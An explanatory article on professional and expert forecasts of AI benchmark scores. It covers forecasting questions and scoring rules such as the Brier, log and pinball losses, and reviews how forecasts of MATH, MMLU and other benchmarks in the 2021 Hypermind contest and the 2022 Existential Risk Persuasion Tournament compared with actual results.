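# Professional forecasts of AI benchmark scores as evidence about the pace of AI progress

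## What is forecast, who forecasts it, and how forecasts are scored

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be mathematics problems, programming exercises or exam questions, and the score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. The state of the art on a benchmark is the highest score that any system has reached by a given date, so it can only rise over time. Popular benchmarks often become saturated, which means that the best systems all score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

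Since 2021, research groups have asked paid forecasters and AI experts to predict the state of the art on particular benchmarks by particular dates. Many of those dates have now passed, so the predictions can be compared with the outcomes. How much we can learn from this comparison about the pace of AI progress depends on who made the forecasts, exactly what they were asked, and how far a result had to be from the forecast to be surprising.

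Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most public argument about AI never comes down to a claim that could turn out false. The paper introduces LEAP, a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction. A forecast of a benchmark score two years from now can turn out false, because somebody other than the forecaster will measure the score, and the result arrives soon. Two people who disagree about what AI will do to the economy by 2040 cannot settle the matter before then, but they may also disagree about next year's test scores. LEAP includes short-range questions partly to find out whether accuracy on them goes with any particular view of the long run. A benchmark score measures performance only on that test, and how far it carries over to other work is a separate question.

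### Who makes the forecasts

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Forecasters who finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy earned the title "superforecaster". The company Good Judgment, which grew out of one of the teams, keeps the list and adds to it from the more than 100,000 users of its public site, based on accuracy, quality and other factors, according to its page *Who are the Superforecasters?* Clients pay superforecasters for their time; the LEAP survey, for example, pays $1,000 for a full year of monthly questionnaires, plus prizes for accuracy. Superforecasters in the tournament stayed accurate from one year to the next, which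 is good evidence of skill at forecasting geopolitical events, but nobody could know beforehand whether that skill would carry over to machine learning.

Other professional forecasters qualify in much the same way, on different sites. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* selects the most accurate and engaged users of its own platform and pays them for eight to ten hours of work a month. They must update their forecasts at least every two weeks and explain their reasoning in writing. The program also admits a few outsiders, who need something like a top-50 rank on a comparable site. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses a record of more than 11,000 resolved questions to choose its "Pro Forecasters" and hires them out to clients.

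Forecasting studies invite domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. Organisers look for citations, papers at leading conferences or a job at a leading AI company. LEAP, for example, recruited computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers this way, and paid them $2,000 a year plus accuracy prizes. Experts know things that generalists have to look up, but many have never had their probability forecasts scored.

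Forecasts also come from the open crowd on Metaculus, where anyone who registers can forecast, and thousands do. Tournaments on the site have cash pools, which the organisers divide by performance. *The Metaculus Cup Series is live* announces a $5,000 pool, part of which is for good comments. Elsewhere on the site, the rewards are a public track record and the interest of forecasting itself.

Survey respondents may have the same credentials as an expert panel, but they are selected differently and have different incentives. A researcher writes to a long list of people, such as everyone with a paper at a certain conference, and only some choose to reply. People with strong views about AI may be more likely to do so. Organisers can reweight the answers to match the age, employer or education of the people they invited, but they cannot correct for differences in opinion because they don't know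 what the non-respondents think. Respondents who are paid have mostly received a fee for taking part, regardless of how careful their answers are. Murphy and colleagues point out that much earlier work on AI relied on such fees. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds framing effects, where the wording of a question changes the answer, and anchoring, where the first number a respondent sees influences their answer. Professionals are also susceptible to both, but they have more incentive to guard against them.

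### The forms a question can take

Take an invented test on which the best system today scores 25 out of 100. An organiser could put the question in any of these ways:

- Will any AI system score at least 50 by the end of 2028? The answer is one probability.
- What will the highest score be at the end of 2028? The answer is a distribution over scores.
- When will a system first score 50? The answer is a distribution over dates.

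These are closer relatives than they look. Write S(t) for the best score reached by date t, and T(s) for the date on which some system first reaches score s. Since the state of the art never falls, the best score on date t is at least s exactly when s was first reached on or before t. Hence

P( S(t) ≥ s ) = P( T(s) ≤ t ).

A complete forecast for the test would give a probability for every pairing of a score with a date, and each form of question covers a different part of that forecast. In practice, people do not have a complete forecast in mind, and the same person may answer two of the forms inconsistently.

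The forms also differ in how much an organiser learns. The single probability is quick to give, but the question resolves the same way whether the final score is 51 or 95. A distribution over scores distinguishes those outcomes. A distribution over dates suits someone who cares about a particular threshold, but it must allow for the threshold not being reached for decades, or ever. Metaculus leaves the end of the range open, so a forecaster can put, say, 15% on "later than the last date shown".

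Few people can draw a whole distribution, so organisers usually ask for quantiles. A forecaster thinks the result has a 25% chance of falling below their 25th percentile and a 50% chance of falling below their median, or 50th percentile. LEAP typically collects the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles. For example, a central 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Metaculus instead has users build a curve from up to five overlapping humps, which allows long tails and double peaks.

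If a forecaster gave only quartiles, we know they gave a 25% chance to a result above their 75th percentile, but not how likely they thought any particular result in that range was. Murphy and colleagues estimate the rest by fitting a smooth curve through each person's three numbers. They warn that the curve may be less reliable in the tails, where the most surprising results fall.

### Resolution criteria

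A forecast of "the best score at the end of 2028" needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide which result counts. For example, a company might announce a score of 62 for an unreleased model that ran code and was scored on its best of 32 attempts at each problem. An independent laboratory might then test the company's public model, without tools and with one attempt per problem, and get 48. Whether a system has reached 50 depends on which of these results the criteria accept.

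Question writers have to decide which AI systems are eligible, including whether internal models count and whether there is a cost limit. They also have to specify which tools a model may use, since access to a search engine or calculator changes what the test measures. They must say whose measurement counts and what happens if that organization stops measuring. They must also specify the version of the test, because benchmark developers correct faulty answers, drop bad items and add harder ones.

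LEAP has detailed rules for its question on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-style mathematics problems. The score comes from Epoch AI, the research group that developed the benchmark. The question covers the three original difficulty levels and excludes a harder fourth level that was then in preparation. If Epoch changes the test in any other way, the organisers will commission a run on the April 2025 version. If no one has published a score in the year before the deadline, perhaps because the test has become too easy to be worth running, at least three outside specialists will advise on the answer. If there is evidence that training on the problems substantially raised a model's score, the organisers may adjust or discard that score.

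Metaculus describes resolution criteria as "akin to a legal contract", but they sometimes fail to settle a question. The site's administrators resolve a question as ambiguous when the facts stay unclear, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question did not foresee them. Nobody gets a score in either case. LEAP's organisers vetted their questions at length and still had to drop one, on AI in school lessons, after panellists read it in opposite ways. The score in a developer's announcement is often not the quantity people were forecasting, so anyone who reads that a model has beaten a forecast should first check that the two match.

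### Combining the forecasts

Most published forecasts are group forecasts, usually summarized by the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. If five people put the chance of some event at 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 23.4%. A single extreme answer has little effect on the median, but in this example the median also doesn't show that two of the five people put the chance at 40% or higher.

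A group's combined forecast tends to be more accurate than most of its members' forecasts because individual errors partly cancel. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and Good Judgment uses a proprietary algorithm. An organiser can also keep only the forecasters with the best records, but *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* notes that individual errors cancel less in a smaller group. Any sensible combination will still contain errors that all the members share, such as forecasting too low.

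For distributions there is a trap. A typical chart shows the spread of the experts' medians, and it is easy to read that band as the group's uncertainty. It is only their disagreement. Imagine fifty experts who all give a median of 40 and all think the result could be anything from 10 to 80: the band on the chart has no width at all. To capture both, Murphy and colleagues build a pooled distribution, which amounts to picking an expert at random and then drawing a result from that expert's curve. Its variance splits exactly in two:

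total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

They acknowledge that pooling also has a drawback, because a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is not itself well calibrated. But the mixture is better for judging how surprising a result is than the band of medians, which may be far too narrow.

### Scoring rules

Once a question resolves, the organiser scores each forecast. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome would reward exaggeration, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with the example of a die. The chance of rolling a six is one in six, or about 17%. A forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

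A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives a worse one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misstating their beliefs. All the scores below are losses, so lower is better, but some authors and sites reverse the sign.

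**The Brier score.** For a yes-or-no event, let p be the forecast probability and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

Brier score = (p − y)².

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every yes-or-no question, which is a useful baseline for someone who knows nothing. The score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is b and reports p, the expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which equals (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The choice of p affects only the squared term, which is zero only when p = b.

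If one forecaster gives a 10% chance that a system reaches 50 on the invented test by the deadline, another gives 40%, and a system does reach 50, their scores are (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The 40% forecaster does much better. If no system does, the scores are 0.01 and 0.16. If 10% was the right probability on the evidence available, the 10% forecaster's expected score is 0.09 and the 40% forecaster's is 0.18, which is twice as bad. Even so, the 40% forecaster gets the much better score one time in ten.

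**The logarithmic score.** Here the loss depends only on the probability given to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome).

The two forecasters above would get 2.30 and 0.92. If a forecaster believes the probability is b but states p, the expected loss is −b ln p − (1 − b) ln(1 − p). Its slope, −b/p + (1 − b)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = b, and the loss rises on either side, so stating one's true belief is again the only way to minimize expected loss. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong has a loss of 4.6. Saying 99.9% raises that loss to 6.9, but lowers the loss from a correct forecast by less than 0.01. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that happens has an infinite loss, which is why Metaculus does not accept anything below 0.1% or above 99.9%. For a distribution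 over scores or dates, the formula uses the forecaster's probability density at the actual result instead of a probability.

The choice between the Brier score and the log score can change which forecaster ranks higher. For example, if two events both happen, a forecaster who gave them probabilities of 1% and 99% has a total Brier score of 0.98, slightly better than the 1.04 of a forecaster who gave each 28%. On total log score, where lower is also better, the second forecaster is far ahead, with 2.5 against 4.6. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule means deciding how heavily to penalize different mistakes.

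**The quantile loss**, also called pinball loss, is for forecasts given as quantiles. Let q be the value quoted for the quantile at level τ (0.95 for the 95th percentile) and let y now be the result. Then

loss = τ × (y − q) if the result is at or above q,
loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the result is below q.

At the median, results above and below the forecast are weighted equally, and the loss is half the size of the miss. At the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 for each point the result lands above the forecast and 0.05 for each point it lands below, a ratio of 19 to 1. This asymmetry makes the rule proper. Raising q slightly reduces the loss by τ per point if the result ends up above q, and increases it by 1 − τ per point if the result ends up below. The forecaster should keep raising q as long as the expected reduction is larger than the expected increase. The two are equal where the probability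 of a result below q equals τ, which is the definition of the quantile. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove this for a wider family of rules that includes the pinball loss.

Two more forecasters predict the best score on the invented test, both with a median of 40. The narrow forecaster's 5th and 95th percentiles are 30 and 55, and the wide forecaster's are 20 and 70. The actual best score is 60.

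| Quantile | Narrow forecaster | Loss | Wide forecaster | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 30 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.50 | 20 | 0.05 × 40 = 2.00 |
| 50th | 40 | 0.50 × 20 = 10.00 | 40 | 0.50 × 20 = 10.00 |
| 95th | 55 | 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 | 70 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 |
| Total | | 16.25 | | 12.50 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the five points between 55 and 60. If the result had been 42, the wide forecaster would have done worse, with a total of 3.50 against 2.25 for the narrow one.

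The scoring rules reward a combination of calibration and sharpness. Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen. About a tenth of the events they give a 10% chance should occur, and about nine in ten results should fall inside their 90% intervals. A forecaster who quotes the long-run average every time can be calibrated but useless, so a good forecast should also be sharp, with its probability concentrated as tightly as calibration permits.

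Even with a proper scoring rule, the way prizes are awarded can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. If a contest has a hundred entrants and one large prize, a respectable score wins nothing, and the best strategy may be to forecast an unusual outcome with extreme confidence. Murphy and colleagues flag this risk for any panel with big prizes for its top performers. Scoring can also distort forecasts on questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, because these can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the end. Averaging scores only up to the moment of resolution would therefore favour forecasters who start near 100% and lower their forecasts over time. Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the question's whole scheduled life, with a score of zero for the days after an early resolution.

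### When a result beats a forecast

From here on, a forecast is "beaten" if the actual score was above the forecast median or the actual date was before it. By that definition, the narrow and wide forecasts were both beaten by 20 points.

A forecaster who states an honest median expects the result to exceed it half the time, and one whose medians are never exceeded is setting them too high. Where the result fell in the forecaster's distribution matters more than the size of the miss in points. The wide forecaster gave more than a 5% chance to scores of 60 and up, so the result was only on the high side. The narrow forecaster gave a 5% chance in total to all scores above 55. If that forecaster is well calibrated, a result in that range should occur on one question in twenty, so seeing one is a reason to at least start suspecting that the forecaster's understanding of the subject was wrong.

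A single result above a forecaster's 95th percentile gives some reason to suspect poor calibration, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster will still see one on about one question in twenty. Over twenty independent questions, the chance of at least one such result is 64%, so someone who looks for one afterwards will probably find it. Four or more would be stronger evidence of poor calibration, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster has less than a 2% chance of seeing that many.

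Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes a lot of data. Suppose every event in a series has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. On ten questions, the 60% forecaster still gets the better Brier score about 35% of the time. The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.01 per question, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it takes well over 300 questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) use sets of 1,000 questions in *ForecastBench*, a test of how well AI systems forecast, and criticise an earlier comparison for having too few questions to support firm conclusions.

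Forecasting exercises about benchmarks fall far short of such numbers. An exercise may have four or five questions on test scores, each taking a year or more to resolve. A forecaster's score also needs a baseline for comparison, since a poor score on a hard question may still be better than a simple trend line would have earned. The questions are also correlated. A single new model can raise the record on a mathematics test, a programming test and a science exam in the same week, and a forecaster who underrated that model will be wrong on all of them. Ten forecasts that failed because of one model release are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and Metaculus gives closely correlated questions less weight in its tournaments for this reason.

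## The 2021 Hypermind contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts from a contest on Hypermind, a site where people win money for accurate probabilities. He explained in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), on the blog Bounded Regret, that his research group had commissioned six questions, two about geopolitics and four about AI capabilities. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool covering the four target dates of 30 June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. For each benchmark and date, participants gave a probability distribution over the highest score AI systems would have reached.

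The contest was open to anyone who signed up, and between 60 and 70 people took part. Steinhardt nevertheless described them as professional forecasters, and the AI blog Planned Obsolescence later called them superforecasters.

Two of the four benchmarks test language models. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had released earlier in 2021, has about 12,000 problems in the style of high-school mathematics contests. In one, the task is to find where a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis, given a point on the line. A model has to produce the exact answer rather than choose from a list of options. The best model at the time scored 6.9%, while the computer science undergraduates the developers tested scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional exams. Random guessing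 gets about 25%, OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 44% without special training, and the developers estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

The other two benchmarks test computer vision. Something Something v2 requires a system to identify the actions in short video clips. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The contest used its adversarial version, which tests robustness more than ability, because it measures how often a system still classifies the photographs correctly after an attacker has altered the pixels to mislead it.

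The results for June 2022 were as follows.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Position in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | High, but inside the interval |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Low, but inside the interval |

According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any MATH score over 20% extremely unlikely. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have two or more results outside the 90% interval only about 5% of the time. The questions were not fully independent, since both big misses were on language-model tests in a year when companies put a lot of effort into language models. But the two records came from different models, so the second miss adds some evidence beyond the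 first. The shortfall on adversarial CIFAR-10 worried Steinhardt because it suggested that safety-related properties were improving more slowly than raw capability.

The MATH forecasts seemed high when they were published. They rose from 12.7% in 2022 to 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt wrote that the 2025 figure changed his view considerably, because he had expected the test to stay hard. The developers of MATH had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

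### A record set on the last day

The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced it in *Minerva* on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

Google built Minerva by training PaLM, an existing language model, further on scientific papers and on web pages that contained mathematics. Minerva worked through each problem step by step 64 times, and its most frequent final answer was the one that counted. Majority voting helps because a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while its correct answers all agree. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports 50.3% with voting and 33.6% with a single answer per problem. Even the lower figure would have been well outside what the forecasters thought plausible.

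If the deadline had been 29 June, the question would have resolved at 6.9%, the best published score before theirs according to Lewkowycz and colleagues. The forecast of 12.7% would then have been 5.8 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low. Forecasters would have overestimated the score on MATH, as they did on adversarial CIFAR-10, and the contest would have produced one bad underestimate, on MMLU, and three results inside the interval or close to the forecast.

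The 6.9% would have been misleading too, because the state of the art includes only published scores. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was already publicly available, and it scored 19.1%. So a model that could beat the forecast existed before the deadline, but nobody had reported its score on the full test.

The forecasts for later dates are a better guide to whether the forecasters were wrong about MATH or only unlucky. If the deadline had been one day earlier, Minerva's score would have counted towards the 2023 question, for which they had predicted 21%. The score was also within two percentage points of their forecast for 2025, with three years to go. Moving the deadline would have helped only one of the four forecasts, so *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) reasonably describes progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

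MMLU does not have this problem. Gopher, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, had already scored 60.0% in December 2021, above the forecast. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, set the record of 67.5% in March 2022, three months before the deadline.

### Were the forecasters at fault?

If Hypermind's participants were careless or unskilled, their mistakes are weak evidence about how predictable the progress was. Steinhardt took this possibility seriously. He calculated that the prize money averaged about $80 per participant for each benchmark, or about $20 for each target date, and the contest paid less for earlier dates. The prizes were also zero-sum, so participants who explained their reasoning in public were helping their rivals.

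Hypermind's website also limited the forecasts people could enter. It did not offer the multi-humped curves that Metaculus does, and on some questions it capped the standard deviation, a measure of a distribution's width. If the cap forced forecasters to give narrower intervals than they believed in, those intervals would miss more often than they should. Before any of the questions had resolved, Eli Lifland, who ranked first on another forecasting site, INFER, complained in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD so low???"

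After the results were in, Lifland, who had been more sceptical than the crowd about both tests, estimated how much the cap had mattered. He thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result if he could have chosen any width, and that the same might be true of the crowd's interval. On MATH, he had not used all the width the site allowed. He thought it 90% likely that the result, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile even without the cap, and he called his prediction "quite poor". The cap therefore partly excuses the MMLU forecast but is a weak excuse for the MATH one.

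Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The group worked in Elicit, which put no limits on the shape of the distribution, and he paid a high hourly rate, so neither of the main excuses for Hypermind's forecasts applies. Minerva's score of 50.3%, reached four years ahead of the date being forecast, was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast.

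A result at the 75th percentile is nothing unusual in itself. But the record can only rise, so the chance that it reaches 50.3% by 2022 cannot be higher than the chance that it does so by 2026:

P(score in 2022 ≥ 50.3%) ≤ P(score in 2026 ≥ 50.3%) ≈ 25%.

Most of that 25% presumably belonged to the later years, so the group's implied probability for June 2022 must have been much smaller. The forecast was for 2026 only, so we can only guess how much smaller. Lifland was also a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's may not be independent evidence.

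AI researchers do not seem to have expected such fast progress either. Steinhardt thought Hypermind's MATH forecasts were aggressive, even though he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was far beyond what any model could do. In 2022 he concluded that the median researcher would probably have done worse than the contest's forecasts. That is plausible, but it is based on conversations, since hardly any researchers had registered a forecast. He later judged that the Hypermind participants either were not especially good at AI questions or were not trying hard enough, but that the strong, AI-focused forecasters he had consulted were surprised too.

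Forecasters in 2021 could have noticed at least one reason to be less certain, even without foreseeing Minerva. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that very few people had tried to do well on MATH yet, and that scores on a new language test can rise quickly once people try. The best score on an earlier test, LAMBADA, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Evans thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, though he admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. Lifland similarly thought he had underrated both how fast scores usually rise on new language benchmarks and how many easy improvements were available after GPT-3 attracted so many people to the field.

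### The second round

After the first results, Steinhardt urged researchers to put their own forecasts on record. On 17 July 2022 he published his forecasts for June 2023, which came from a one-hour exercise with his research group.

The MATH record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or about 2.9 points a month by Steinhardt's reckoning. At that pace it would reach 85% by June 2023. But scores on other benchmarks had often jumped at first and then slowed down, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace and got 71%. The group also added up the estimated gains from possible improvements to Minerva, such as more training or a better method than majority voting for choosing among its answers, and again got about 71%. Steinhardt allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress. After seeing that the Metaculus crowd's median was 74%, he raised his own to 73%. For MMLU his median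 was 82%, close to the Metaculus crowd's.

Hypermind's medians at that point were 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU, and Steinhardt said in advance that the second one looked too low. Chinchilla held the MMLU record with 67.5%, but it had only 54.9% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva had 75.0%. A model that matched the better of the two in every area would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

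for a total of 74.2%. In other words, Hypermind's median for a year ahead was lower than the score that one could expect from combining the strengths of two existing models.

OpenAI researchers reached 69.6% on MATH with a version of GPT-4 they had trained further on mathematics, and GPT-4 itself scored 86.4% on MMLU. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, and Steinhardt judged its forecasts slightly better than his own. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had adjusted his MATH forecast towards the crowd's.

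Hypermind's participants had until 14 August to update, four weeks longer than the forecasters Steinhardt compared them with, but their MMLU forecast was still far too low, and the result was again well outside their distribution. They did well on MATH, where Steinhardt scored them above both himself and Metaculus because their distribution was narrower and still contained the result. One participant thought that Hypermind's forecasters were less informed than those elsewhere, and suspected that seeing the current record next to the question made them forecast lower. The same person wondered whether the aggregate still included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated.

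That participant had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasting a benchmark score partly means predicting when companies will announce results they already have, and some of the people best placed to make that prediction have promised not to make it.

Two questions are too few to establish that Steinhardt or Metaculus had become well calibrated. When Steinhardt checked his reasoning, he found that he had correctly expected larger models to drive the gains on MMLU, and that most of the improvements he had listed for MATH had happened. But he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. He also compared his forecasts with those from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants had predicted 2024 scores on the same two tests, and provisionally ranked the participants between Metaculus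 and Hypermind.

Metaculus now shows what appear to be the final forecasts before its MATH and MMLU questions closed, not the forecasts from July 2022. For the June 2023 target, the median on *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* is 76.3%, with quartiles of 70.7% and 79.5%, so the result of 69.6% was just below the lower quartile. The median on *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* is 86.6%, almost exactly right. GPT-4's MMLU score was public by the time that question closed, so the median reflects knowledge of the answer rather than foresight.

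### Whether a calculator counts

In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The score came too late for the June 2023 question, but it was almost 15 points above the result that settled that question. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether the GPT-4 score should count.

The written rules did not cover running code. They allowed a model to use scratch space for its working and to train on anything except the test set, and they left ambiguous cases to Steinhardt's judgement.

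One commenter, who had helped collect the human scores on MATH, said the questions were always meant to be answered without a calculator. The people who took the test did not have one, and the American contests that supplied many of the problems forbid them. A short program can often solve a problem from one of these contests, the AIME, by trying a thousand possible numbers, so a high score might only show that the model can write a simple script. The commenter did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on permit them.

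Others replied that the question's text didn't exclude tools, and that it makes little sense to ignore tools AI systems can plainly use if the purpose is to track what those systems can do. One argued that the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a neural network could in principle contain its own calculator. The other side answered that everybody understands the difference between banning calculators in an exam and banning mental arithmetic.

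Either rule would be reasonable if it were set before people made their forecasts. According to the commenter who opposed tools, the restriction came from an early 2022 comment on a different Metaculus question about MATH. The first round of the Hypermind contest had already stopped taking entries at the end of September 2021, so some of its participants may have been forecasting scores with tools and others scores without them.

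It could have made a difference even in 2022. *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (2021), by Drori and colleagues, describes a system that turned each problem into a program and ran it. In a version dated 1 June 2022, four weeks before the deadline, they report that this raised accuracy from 8.8% to 81.1% on topics from MATH. A reply, *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022), objects that SymPy, a standard algebra package, solved the problems, while the neural network only translated them into code.

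The day before Google announced Minerva, the best reported accuracy was 6.9% without code and about 81% with it. The forecast of 12.7% was therefore too high if code was not allowed, and would have been far too low if it was. The 81% result may not have qualified even if code was allowed. Lewkowycz and colleagues found it hard to compare their results with earlier work by the team that reported it, because that work covered only 90 MATH problems and changed how they were formatted.

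### How the two tests ended

By the end of 2024, the best score on MATH was 94.8%, which left little to forecast. That score answered the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which asked for the best result before 2025. Hypermind's original forecast for June 2025, which had surprised Steinhardt by being so high, was 52%. In July 2022, Metaculus forecasters, who knew about Minerva by then, expected 88% by June 2025, still about seven points below the score reached in 2024.

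Forecasting for the last date in Steinhardt's own series of questions closed in June 2025. That autumn, Metaculus still listed *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) as awaiting resolution. Developers had largely switched to a 500-problem subset of MATH, on which the best models were scoring above 97%.

On MMLU, later models passed GPT-4's 86.4% and then 90%, roughly the level that the benchmark's creators had estimated for experts. The Metaculus crowd had predicted 93% for June 2025. That forecast is hard to check to the exact percentage point because model developers often produced their MMLU scores by inconsistent or problematic methods, as Mai and Liang (2024) found in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. They set up a leaderboard that gives every model the same simple prompts.

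## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

While Steinhardt was preparing his second round of forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute was running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a much larger exercise that covered two of the same tests. It lasted from June to October 2022. Its main subject was the chance that nuclear war, AI, engineered diseases or some other cause would kill a large part of humanity by 2100. The organisers added shorter-range questions, some about AI benchmarks, to learn whether the people who did well on these held any particular view of the long-run dangers.

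### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, swaps these two numbers, but the breakdown of experts by field adds up to 80: 32 in AI, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 who studied long-run risks in general.

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields, and the AI experts may have been unusually interested in fast AI progress. The organisers chose the experts from several hundred volunteers, some of whom had heard about the tournament through blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about AI. Experts also dropped out more often (51%, against 19% of superforecasters).

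Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, described the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage, and they produced more than five million words.

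According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised to pay accuracy prizes for the 2024 and 2030 questions after those dates had passed. For outcomes too distant to check, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. They also offered prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast better.

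Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, but each person was assigned only a random subset of the 45 shorter-range ones, so few specialists answered each of those. Around 30 superforecasters but only five to nine AI experts answered each of the questions Hadshar analysed, which were about when advanced AI would arrive. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports similar numbers for questions about the inputs to AI training, with five to seven AI experts.

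Figures from so few people can be unstable. Five AI experts in the tournament gave a median chance of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When the organisers later surveyed 23 AI experts on the same question, the median was 5%. The size of the group may not be the only reason for the difference, because the survey offered no reward for accuracy, but the gap is large enough that readers should be cautious about relying on any one expert figure.

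### Four results on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute apparently counts each target date as a separate question, since the tournament had only 59 questions in all. In September 2025 it published an accuracy study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes.

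| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on passages several thousand words long. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, who must write full proofs. AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also publicly given odds on AI doing so.

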